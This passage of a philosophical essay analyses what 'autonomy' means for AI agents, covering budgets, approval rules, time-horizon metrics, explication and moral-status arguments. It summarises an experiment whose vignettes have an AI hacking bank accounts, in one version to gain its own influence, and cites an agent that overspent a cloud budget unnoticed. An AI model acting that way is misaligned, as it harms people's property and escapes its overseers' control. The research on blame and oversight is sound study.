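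Foster also says that each of the four properties occurs separately in older software. Background programs, for example, have long acted without prompting. He thinks a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of computers in the state its owner wants, may be autonomous in how it runs, but denies that it is an agent because its developer fixed its policy in advance. A system can therefore be autonomous without being an agent in Foster's sense, so the resource condition on agency does not automatically apply to autonomy. Even if unlimited computing meant that the planner was not an agent, it could still decide when to act.

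### Limits and budgets

Foster also distinguishes a resource limit from a resource budget. An operating system limits a process's memory and processor time regardless of the process's purpose, and terminates the process if it exceeds those limits. An agent with a budget has to decide how much to use by weighing the value of its goal against the resources it is likely to need and any constraints its principal has set. It might use more for an important goal than for a minor one.

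Budgets of this kind can cover money, time, tokens or even risk, such as the probability of an irreversible error. Foster thinks an agent whose budget runs low should simplify its approach, accept lower quality or negotiate for more, rather than fail abruptly as a process does. Stopping an agent may waste what it has learned and leave its plans half finished, so the value of letting it continue also matters.

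Foster suggests enforcing important limits outside the agent rather than relying on its judgment alone, for instance with a "budget governor", a small trusted program that can block spending regardless of what the agent proposes. In one scenario that motivates this, an agent monitoring a cloud service detects a problem, rents more computers and runs diagnostic tools, and nobody notices the cost until it has exceeded the budget.

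Suppose an operating system limits a process to one gigabyte of memory, while an agent has a one-gigabyte budget that it can divide among its tasks as it likes. If the agent is more autonomous than the process, it is because the agent controls the allocation, since both have the same amount of memory. A user could take that control away without reducing the budget, by specifying how much memory each task gets.

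Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, define autonomy in terms of this kind of authority. They distinguish autonomy as a capability, which comes from an agent's knowledge and experience, from autonomy as a right, which is permission to allocate resources and carry out decisions independently. They concentrate on the right. In their view, an agent's decision is a constrained optimisation problem, and the limits of its authority are a constraint "beyond standard resource limitations". One simple way to write this is that the agent chooses the plan *x* with the highest value *V*(*x*), provided that

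*c*(*x*) ≤ *B* and *x* ∈ *P*

where *c*(*x*) is the cost of the plan, *B* is the budget and *P* is the set of plans that the agent has permission to carry out. As *B* grows without bound, the first condition stops excluding anything, but the second is unaffected. An agent with unlimited money may still have permission to carry out only one plan.

Money can also appear in the second condition. Suppose a company gives an AI assistant £5,000 for travel but requires it to ask before making any booking over £200. The £5,000 is a budget, and the £200 is a limit on the assistant's authority, set in pounds. Raising that limit to £1,000 would let the assistant make more decisions without asking, with the same budget.

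### Why time horizons do not measure freedom from control

News stories often illustrate the growing autonomy of AI agents with a figure in hours, usually from METR, an organisation that tests AI models and estimates their "time horizons". Reid and colleagues reproduce a METR chart of the length of tasks, mainly in software engineering, that agents can complete with an 80% success rate. Task length here means how long the task takes human professionals.

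An agent might finish a task in ten minutes that takes a skilled programmer four hours. It gets credit for a four-hour task, although it worked alone for at most ten minutes. Another agent might take all day on the same task because it has to wait for a person to approve each command.

In January 2026, METR estimated 50% time horizons of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March cut its figures for recent models by up to a fifth. By May, its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. These figures show a large increase in capability. But if one company made Opus 4.5 ask before every command while another let Claude 3.7 Sonnet run freely, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be the more autonomous agent despite its much shorter time horizon.

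Reid and colleagues say that the agents on the chart complete their tasks "autonomously", but the word describes the test conditions, in which nobody helps the agent, not what the test measures. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accordingly discuss this kind of measurement under goal complexity rather than autonomy. A long time horizon may still be a good reason to give an agent more autonomy, because an agent that can finish long tasks needs less help.

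How long an agent actually runs unattended is closer to what Feng and Reid mean by autonomy, but is also misleading. Karpathy's agent ran for two days on experiments of about five minutes each, and a thermostat can run for years. Running time also depends on resources. An agent that stops after an hour because it has used up its tokens may have been just as free from control during that hour as one that runs for days.

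### One coding agent, two budgets

A made-up example can separate the effect of a budget from that of oversight. A company uses a coding agent to find and fix a bug. In each attempt, the agent reads code, edits it and runs the tests, which uses about 10,000 tokens. The company can give it a total of 50,000 tokens or 5 million. It can also let the agent edit freely or require a programmer's approval before each edit.

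| Token budget | No approval needed | Approval before each edit |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Up to 5 attempts; the agent decides which edits to make | Up to 5 attempts; a programmer decides whether each edit goes ahead |
| 5 million | Up to 500 attempts; the agent decides which edits to make | Up to 500 attempts; a programmer decides whether each edit goes ahead |

A larger budget lets the agent make more attempts, while the approval rule changes who has the final say over each one. By Reid's definition, the agent has high autonomy without the approval rule and low autonomy with it, whatever its budget. Feng's definition gives a similar result. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, extra tokens might raise the agent's score by letting it complete more tasks, but the approval rule would still keep the agent below the higher levels.

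The agent with 5 million tokens and a programmer checking its edits will probably fix more bugs than the agent with 50,000 tokens and no supervision. So the more successful agent can be the less autonomous one. Under the approval rule, the larger budget also means up to 500 human interventions instead of five. Counting interventions would therefore make the agent seem far less autonomous with the larger budget, although a programmer checks every edit with either budget. The share of decisions the agent makes alone would be a better measure.

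Budgets and autonomy will still often increase together. Foster points out that human attention is itself a scarce resource. If each approval takes a minute, 500 approvals take more than eight hours, so a company that pays for 5 million tokens is likely to drop the approval rule, or at least limit it to risky edits. In practice, a large budget may therefore be a fair sign of high autonomy.

### When a small budget is a form of control

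Budgets and oversight may not be separate, since a manager can oversee work by releasing funds a little at a time. Some of the definitions support this view. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow control to come from a mechanism as well as a person, and the Commission's guidelines say that human intervention can be indirect, through automated controls that let people supervise a system.

Suppose the company drops the approval rule but gives the agent only 10,000 tokens at a time. After each attempt, a programmer reviews the result and decides whether to provide another 10,000. This is almost the same as the approval rule, because the programmer can end the work whenever she dislikes its direction. If the agent can foresee this, it has a reason to make edits she will like.

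But suppose the agent automatically receives another 10,000 tokens every ten minutes, whatever it has done. Its allowance is just as small, yet nobody is using it to influence the edits. The programmer's control came from being able to refuse more tokens based on what the agent had done. She could have the same control with a much larger allowance by reviewing the work every million tokens, though she would use it less often.

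A budget can also control an agent without any inspection. Suppose there are three ways to fix the bug: a quick patch that uses 8,000 tokens, a better repair that uses 30,000 and a complete redesign that uses 200,000. If a manager who wants the quick patch sets the budget at 10,000 tokens, the agent has no other way to fix the bug, so she has made the decision just as if she had ordered the patch.

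If the budget was 10,000 tokens only because the company had used up the rest of its monthly allowance, the agent would have the same single option, but nobody would have chosen that option for it. Under definitions that concern outside control, such as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, the agent could still be autonomous. Raz would be less willing to call it autonomous, because he thinks an autonomous life also needs an adequate range of options. The manager could also leave the agent with only that option without limiting its tokens, by forbidding the other two repairs.

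A spending cap that favours no particular repair is a harder case. It determines when the agent has to stop, but not which edits it makes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's highest level is for agents that can do everything "without oversight or control", which on a strict reading excludes any agent with an enforced cap. On that reading, Foster's budget governor would prevent full autonomy even if it never blocked anything.

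If that strict reading is right, full autonomy requires that nobody impose a budget on the agent, which is the opposite of requiring the agent to have one. The manager likewise took a decision away from the agent by setting a 10,000-token budget, and raising it to 200,000 would give that decision back. So the more convincing the objection is, the less it supports making a limited budget part of the definition of autonomy.

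## Keeping a technical sense apart from philosophical accounts

A company that stops requiring programmers to approve its coding agent's edits may start calling the agent autonomous, meaning only that it edits code without approval. The company is free to stipulate this meaning. "The agent is autonomous" then abbreviates "the agent edits code without approval", so both sentences have the same implications, for instance that no programmer will stop a bad edit before it takes effect.

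The stipulation fails when somebody draws a conclusion that depends on a different meaning of the word. Most readers learned "autonomous" as a description of adults who run their own lives, and a definition on page 2 may not stop them, or the writer, from thinking of such people on page 30. The invented word "raimex" is safer, because nobody believes anything about raimexes except what follows from the definition.

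### How the argument goes wrong

In full, the faulty argument is:

1. Autonomous beings deserve respect.
2. This coding agent is autonomous.
3. Therefore, this coding agent deserves respect.

The argument equivocates, because it uses "autonomous" in two senses. It would be valid if the word had the same meaning in both premises. But the first premise is plausible only if the word means something like "capable of self-government", as it does for Kant, and the second is true only because the company uses the word for editing code without approval. With the meanings written out, the premises are that beings that can govern themselves deserve respect and that this agent edits code without approval. These premises don't establish whether the agent deserves respect.

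Using one meaning of "autonomy" throughout makes the argument valid but leaves it with an implausible or unsupported premise. Under the company's meaning, the first premise implies that a script that reformats files every night deserves respect. Under the philosophical meaning, the second premise needs evidence that the agent governs itself, which the lack of an approval rule does not provide.

The premise that anything that edits code without approval can govern itself would connect the two meanings, but the nightly script is a counterexample. A more plausible premise might be that an agent can govern itself if it sets its own goals, reflects on them and revises them for reasons. Somebody would then have to show that the coding agent does all these things, and Karpathy's overnight agent did not set its own goal.

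The version of the argument about responsibility has another gap. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, describe autonomy as necessary for responsibility. An autonomous being might still not be responsible, because responsibility may also require an ability to understand why an action was wrong. The argument therefore needs a premise that autonomy is sufficient for responsibility, as well as one that connects the two meanings of autonomy.

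People can make the same mistake in the opposite direction. Suppose a manager accepts that only beings that make their own laws are autonomous. She concludes that her coding agent is not autonomous and so will do nothing overnight without approval. But the agent may still delete a database. In practice, this mistake could do more harm than giving a coding agent respect it doesn't deserve.

Confusing two senses of "autonomous" can also add a resource condition that nobody stipulated. Some biological theorists hold that an autonomous agent would fall apart if it stopped maintaining itself. The company never claimed that its autonomous coding agent maintained itself, so this view doesn't imply that the agent has a stake in its electricity supply.

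### Moral status

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. People are especially likely to equivocate when discussing whether AI systems have moral status, because they draw on both computer science and philosophy. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, observes that the two fields sometimes use "agency" and "autonomy" in completely different senses. In AI, an agent's goals come from outside, whereas philosophers expect agents to have deliberated about their intentions. So we can infer almost nothing about an AI agent's moral status from an announcement that it worked autonomously for three days, meaning without human intervention.

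Some philosophers do ground moral status in agency, however, and they need not be confusing the two senses. In their view, a being with goals of its own has something that others can wrongly frustrate, whether or not it can feel pain. They can put their argument without using the word "autonomous" at all:

1. Any being that forms, weighs and revises its own goals has moral status.
2. This AI system forms, weighs and revises its own goals.
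3. Therefore, this AI system has moral status.

This argument is valid. Critics can reject the first premise, perhaps because they think only beings with feelings can be wronged, or ask for evidence for the second. That evidence would concern where the system's goals come from and what makes it change them. Hours of unsupervised work would count for little, because a thermostat can run unsupervised for years without having any moral status, and a prisoner who works under constant supervision still has full moral status.

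Spiegel considers an intermediate position based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work. Dennett calls something an intentional system if we can treat it as having purposes. He thinks that being an intentional system is necessary but not sufficient for being a moral agent. Spiegel suggests that artificial agents could have a moral status similar to that of infants and complex sentient animals, which are also intentional systems but not moral agents.

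The comparison helps separate respect from responsibility. Nobody blames a baby for crying at night, but its parents still owe it care. It helps less in deciding whether an AI system has moral status, because babies and sentient animals can also suffer, and that may be why they matter. Anyone who thinks having purposes is enough for moral status has to say what kind, since we can also treat a simple chess program as trying to win.

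Spiegel also doubts that there is an absolute boundary between autonomy and automatism, because learning algorithms are more independent of their programmers than coffee machines are. But it is not clear that this independence brings an algorithm any closer to making its own laws, since it may only make the algorithm harder to predict. The difference therefore may not give a learning algorithm even slightly more moral status than a coffee machine.

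None of this shows that AI systems lack moral status, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

### Replacing a vague concept

A technical sense can be better or worse even though a stipulation cannot be false. Carnap's method of explication, which the ordered pair illustrated earlier, provides a way to judge it. De Benedetto (2023) quotes Carnap's description of explication as turning an "inexact, prescientific concept" into a new exact one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, lists four criteria for the new concept:

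- **Similarity.** It should preserve the uses of the old concept that matter for the purpose in hand.
- **Exactness.** It should fit into a clear and precise framework.
- **Fruitfulness.** It should help people to state laws or connect one theory with another.
- **Simplicity.** It should be as simple as the other three criteria allow.

All four are matters of degree, and they can conflict. The everyday concept of a fish once included whales. Biologists excluded whales, which made their concept less similar to the everyday one but more useful for research.

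Carnap's own work on confirmation shows how explication can expose an equivocation. Scientists say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, but this can mean two things:

- H is likely given E: P(H | E) is above some threshold, such as 0.9.
- E makes H more likely than before: P(H | E) > P(H).

Suppose a positive test raises the probability that a patient has a rare disease from 0.1% to 5%. The test confirms the disease in the second sense but not in the first. Carl Hempel showed that several plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap found that some of these principles were about the first sense and others about the second, so nobody should have combined them. Carnap himself had confused the two senses in parts of the first edition of his book.

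We can apply the criteria to resource limits by comparing two explications of "autonomous" for software agents. The first is "acts without outside involvement", a simplified version of Feng's definition. The second adds "and has finite computing power".

Both explications fit every agent anyone has built and differ only on imaginary ones, such as the unlimited planner, so they do about equally well on similarity. "Finite" is exact enough, although Wang's "insufficient" would be harder to apply, because someone would have to decide which tasks the resources must be insufficient for. The first explication is simpler, but simplicity matters only once the other criteria are satisfied, so the choice depends mostly on fruitfulness.

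Many useful generalisations hold only for limited agents, which have to ration their attention, for example. A defender of the second explication could cite these in its favour, but we can state them as generalisations about "resource-bounded autonomous agents", a phrase in the title of Ortega's thesis. Under the first explication, we can also ask what happens to an autonomous agent as its resources grow without bound. Under the second, the agent would by definition stop being autonomous once its resources were unlimited, whatever had happened to its control over its choices. The first explication therefore seems more fruitful for software agents.

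A biologist who studies cells may reasonably prefer a concept that includes self-maintenance. Carnap's method allows several explications of one vague concept for different purposes, without any one of them being the correct one. Brun (2015) goes further and argues that describing explications as definitions is confused, and that they are better seen as re-engineering a concept for theoretical purposes.

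The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept does not solve a philosophical problem, but is "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear once the language is precise. Each seems right about part of the debate over autonomy. Once we have said what a thermostat does and who set it, there may be no further question about whether it is really autonomous. But saying that nobody approves an AI agent's edits does not answer someone who asks whether the agent deserves respect.

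### Dropping the word

Explication replaces a troublesome word, but avoiding the word for a while can also help. *Verbal Disputes*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, starts with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if that means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. People who agree about how the man and the squirrel moved can disagree only about what "going round" means.

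Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression means. His test is to ban the expression and see whether the parties still disagree about any sentence that would help settle the original dispute. If they can't find one, the dispute was probably verbal. For questions of the form "What is X?", he also suggests replacing X with two new terms. For example, "freedom₁" might be the ability to do what one wants and "freedom₂" the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. If two philosophers agree about what each kind of freedom is worth and whether moral responsibility requires it, they were probably disagreeing only about which one to call "freedom".

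Suppose Anna says that the unlimited planner cannot be autonomous and Ben says that it can. We ask them to describe the planner without using the word "autonomous". If both say that it generates its own goals, controls which plan it carries out, and never has to ration its thinking, they may agree about everything except the word. We could then say that the planner has autonomy₁, which is self-direction, but lacks autonomy₂, which is self-direction under a limit on computing.

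Other people would still disagree after the ban. Someone who accepts the argument from Simon's theory thinks the planner's goals and information leave it nothing to decide. Her opponent may answer that it still has to decide between values that have no common measure, as Sartre's young man did. They disagree about what the planner can do. Similarly, a biological theorist may hold that nothing could matter to a being that needed no upkeep, while a critic thinks a cause or a friend could. This second dispute may be partly about the word "matter", in which case Chalmers would ban that word too and repeat the test.

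So the dispute over resource limits is verbal between some people and substantive between others, as Chalmers thinks the dispute over free will is. His test of banning the disputed word will miss a real dispute if the word is so basic that no other words can express the disagreement. "Good" may be such a word, but "autonomous" probably isn't, because people can talk about goals, choices and control instead.

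Sometimes people cannot avoid the word "autonomy". Chalmers points out that the meaning of "murder" has serious consequences if a law uses the word, and that words such as "torture" affect people's attitudes however carefully a philosopher distinguishes their senses. Lawyers who apply the EU's AI Act likewise have to decide what "autonomy" means there. The word is also flattering when applied to a person, so a company may want to use it for a product even if "unsupervised" would be more accurate.

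### Labels, degrees and other words

The easiest way to keep a technical sense separate is to label it. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) put 'agent' and 'action' in quotation marks when they mean the computer scientist's sense. A company could write "approval-free autonomy". The faulty argument would then need the premise that beings with approval-free autonomy deserve respect, which few people would accept. But other people may leave out the label when they repeat the claim, and quotation marks are lost in speech.

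Another way to separate the senses is to distinguish weak from strong autonomy, as Yamada (2025) does in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*. A weakly autonomous agent chooses its own actions to pursue goals set from outside, while a strongly autonomous agent also sets its own goals and values. In Yamada's model, a reactive system can perceive, remember, describe and move. It becomes weakly autonomous when it gains a function that combines perception and memory to select actions, and strongly autonomous when it can also restructure its own functions, including the one that evaluates actions. Neither level requires a resource limit, so a planner with unlimited resources and its own goals could be strongly autonomous.

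This distinction is more informative than quotation marks because it specifies what the weaker agent lacks. But "weak" and "strong" suggest different amounts of one thing, and Yamada does describe autonomy as a continuous spectrum, so a reader might conclude that a weakly autonomous agent deserves some respect. Strong autonomy is also not clearly the same as Kant's, since Yamada's model does not assume that the agent reasons or is conscious. The distinction also leaves out supervision. An agent that chose its own goals but needed approval for every step would be strongly autonomous by Yamada's definition but have little autonomy on Feng's scale.

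A writer can also use a different word. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, recommends "automated driving" instead of "autonomous driving", and thinks "automated" also suits "autonomous" systems in general. He says engineers first used "autonomous" for systems that were more flexible than conveyor belts and robot assembly lines. On an assembly line, designers specify both the goal and each step towards it. An "autonomous" system had some choice of steps, but its goals and rules still came from people. Rehak says the proper technical term is "contextual autonomous capability", which at least indicates that the capability is limited to certain settings.

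"Automated" blocks the faulty argument, because nobody thinks automated things deserve respect. But it blurs the difference Thórisson and Helgason wanted to preserve between a washing machine and an agent that plans its own work. "Unsupervised" would be better for a coding agent that needs no approval, though it doesn't indicate how much the agent can plan.

The car industry has tried to discourage the word "autonomous" through a technical standard. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) defines six levels of driving automation, from none at level 0 to full automation at level 5. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022), SAE's magazine, reports that "autonomous" has been a deprecated term in the standard since its first edition. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that SAE avoids the word because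 the public, the industry and state laws use it in different ways. SAE also prefers to describe the driving task as automated rather than the vehicle, since a car's automated driving feature may be switched off.

Clause 7.1.1 of the standard, *Autonomous*, gives examples of the confusion. Some people use "autonomous" only for level 5 and others for every level, while some state laws apply it from about level 3 upwards. It adds that autonomy in law means a capacity for self-governance, and that "autonomous" is a misnomer for automated driving technology in this sense too.

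The clause does allow that a driving system may be autonomous if it performs all its functions "independently and self-sufficiently". A system that depends on communication or cooperation with outside entities is cooperative instead, so a car that needs messages from traffic lights would not be autonomous. This condition concerns outside help and does not require the car's own resources to be limited. A car with unlimited computing on board might need fewer messages and so meet the condition more easily.

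SAE's advice against using the word "autonomy" has had limited success outside engineering. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted SAE's levels of driving automation into a scale of autonomy for AI agents.

### Whether engineers need the word at all

Better labels would not satisfy the roboticist Tim Smithers. In *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents* (1997), he calls the use of "autonomous" in AI and robotics weak, because existing terms make all of its distinctions better, and varied, because it does not express a single concept. He thinks that biology, philosophy, ethics and law share one concept, that of making laws for oneself, and that loose usage has deprived engineers of it.

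His first complaint is fair for many uses of the word. If "autonomous" means only that nobody intervenes, "unsupervised" means the same thing with less risk. The complaint is less fair for definitions such as Luck and d'Inverno's, which picks out agents that generate their own goals, because neither "unsupervised" nor "automatic" expresses that.

The other fields probably do not share one concept of autonomy. Varela considers a bacterium autonomous because it produces itself, but it makes no laws in Kant's sense. An engineer who borrowed from biology and philosophy would therefore still have to choose between their concepts.

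Smithers also has a practical reason for wanting robots that make their own laws. The places where people live and work have a stable large-scale structure, but their details change unpredictably, so a robot there will often face situations it has never met. Smithers thinks self-regulation will not be enough. This argument gives a reason to build such robots, but it does not make autonomy depend on resource limits.

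Some people reject the search for one correct concept of autonomy. They treat the word as a tool for describing and organising the world, and hold that the limits of a machine's autonomy vary with the conceptual framework and the social setting. An engineer can correctly call a robot autonomous because it copes with misplaced parts, while a judge deciding whom to punish can correctly deny that it is. On this view, whether machines become as autonomous as people depends not only on how capable they are but also on how people choose to use the concept and what they choose to expect of machines.

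The view is close to Carnap's in allowing different concepts for different purposes. It also explains why the faulty argument is tempting, because the engineer's sentence is true in the factory but false in court. However, the judge cannot tell from context alone which standard to use. She still needs a reason to think that a certain kind of control makes someone responsible.

### A model for philosophers and engineers

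Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil try to bring the two senses closer together by building a model of agency that could apply to animals and machines. They start from the idea that some things are "up to" an agent. It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair, and nothing is up to an electric door.

In the model, three factors always influence what is up to an agent:

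- its accessible history, which is what it has learned and achieved;
- its adaptive repertoire, which is the range of ways it can interact with its environment;
- its external environment.

The agent's actions and goals change these factors in turn. An agent starts with some goals from its designer or from evolution, but can also develop new ones. A capuchin monkey that has learned to open food with a stone may start trying to crack open other objects.

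Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil distinguish being self-driven from being authentic. A robotic laboratory that forms hypotheses, tests them and uses the results to form new ones is self-driven, because it can run for a long time without human feedback. An agent is also authentic, meaning that its actions depend on its individual experience. They judged that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents in this sense. They thought characters in one computer simulation, which made plans based on their own memories, might count as agents within that simulation.

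Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's model characterises an agent's autonomy by how the three factors restrict it, but these restrictions need not be shortages of anything. A planner with unlimited resources could remember everything that had happened to it, and its history would still influence what it did. They also say that an agent's behaviour is never fully predictable "to us", because we cannot know everything it has experienced. As in Azadi's account, this is a limit on the observer rather than the agent.

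Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil avoid equivocation mainly by claiming less than Kant does. They leave out self-governance, which they think requires some form of consciousness, and treat humans as a special group of agents that have it. They say that we would trust AI systems with responsibilities only if the systems were rational and moral agents like us. So a machine that fitted their model would be an agent in a sense that philosophers of animal action might accept, but we would need a further argument to show that it was responsible for what it did.

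### An experiment on causality and blame

Carro and Lagnado tested how ordinary people divide causality and blame between a person and an AI system. They recruited English-speaking participants in the UK and the US through Prolific and gave them a story about a bank robbery. In the story, a user called Henry Brown talks to a powerful AI system, which then hacks hundreds of the bank's accounts. Participants rated how much Brown and the AI each caused the losses and how much each was to blame, on separate scales from 0 to 100. They also rated how well each could have foreseen the outcome, and how likely the losses would have been without each.

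In the first study, 50 people read that Brown asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI itself chose to do so by hacking. On average, they rated the AI's causality at 80 and Brown's at 42.

The second study compared three versions of the story. In the low-agency version, Brown tells the AI to make money by hacking the bank. In the medium-agency version, he asks only for money and the AI decides to hack. In the high-agency version, he merely mentions his political ambitions, after which the AI decides that money would increase its own influence and hacks the bank to get it. Carro and Lagnado give the number of recruits as 159, although the group sizes they report, 54, 56 and 52, add up to 162. The average ratings were:

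| Version | Who chose the goal | Who chose hacking | Causality: AI | Causality: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agency | User | User | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Medium agency | User | AI | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| High agency | AI | AI | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Participants considered the user the main cause when he had ordered the hacking, even though the AI carried it out, but considered the AI the main cause when it had chosen the hacking. Carro and Lagnado think this suggests that autonomy affected these judgments.

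In Yamada's terms, the AI has weak autonomy in the medium-agency version and strong autonomy in the high-agency one. Ratings for the two versions did not differ significantly. With just over 50 participants per group, the study could have missed a modest difference, but it found no sign that participants reserved blame for an AI that set its own goals. They blamed the AI heavily once it chose the means, although many philosophers would require much more before holding it responsible.

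Three further studies, each with 160 recruits, varied who was involved:

- **Swapped roles.** When an AI asked a man to make money and he decided to hack the bank, participants gave him 93 for causality and the AI 27. An AI that made the same decision in the second study got 80.
- **A developer.** When Brown ordered the hacking and the AI's developer had ignored warnings from safety tests, participants gave Brown 86 for causality, the developer 78 and the AI 54.
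- **A divided AI.** When the AI consisted of a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, and Brown had asked only for money, participants gave the tool 78, the model 69 and Brown 25.

The results therefore depended on more than how much control each party had. A human got a higher causality rating than an AI for the same decision. Mentioning a developer or dividing the AI in two lowered the user's ratings, and the reduction was significant when he had asked only for money.

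The experiment does not show what effect the word "autonomous" has. The medium-agency story says the AI decided "autonomously" to hack the bank, and the high-agency story also uses the word. The low-agency story leaves it out, but also calls the user, Brown, "malicious" and has him order a crime. The word, the AI's control and the user's guilt all changed together, so any of them could have affected the ratings. Researchers could isolate the word by giving two groups the same medium-agency story, with "autonomously" deleted from one copy. If the group that saw the word blamed the AI more, the word would have influenced them without adding any information about what the AI did.

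High ratings for blame do not show that the AI deserved blame. Carro and Lagnado say they studied how people make such judgments, not how people should make them. The stories also do not mention any limit on the AI's computing power, time or budget, so the ratings cannot show whether people think of an autonomous agent as one with limited resources.
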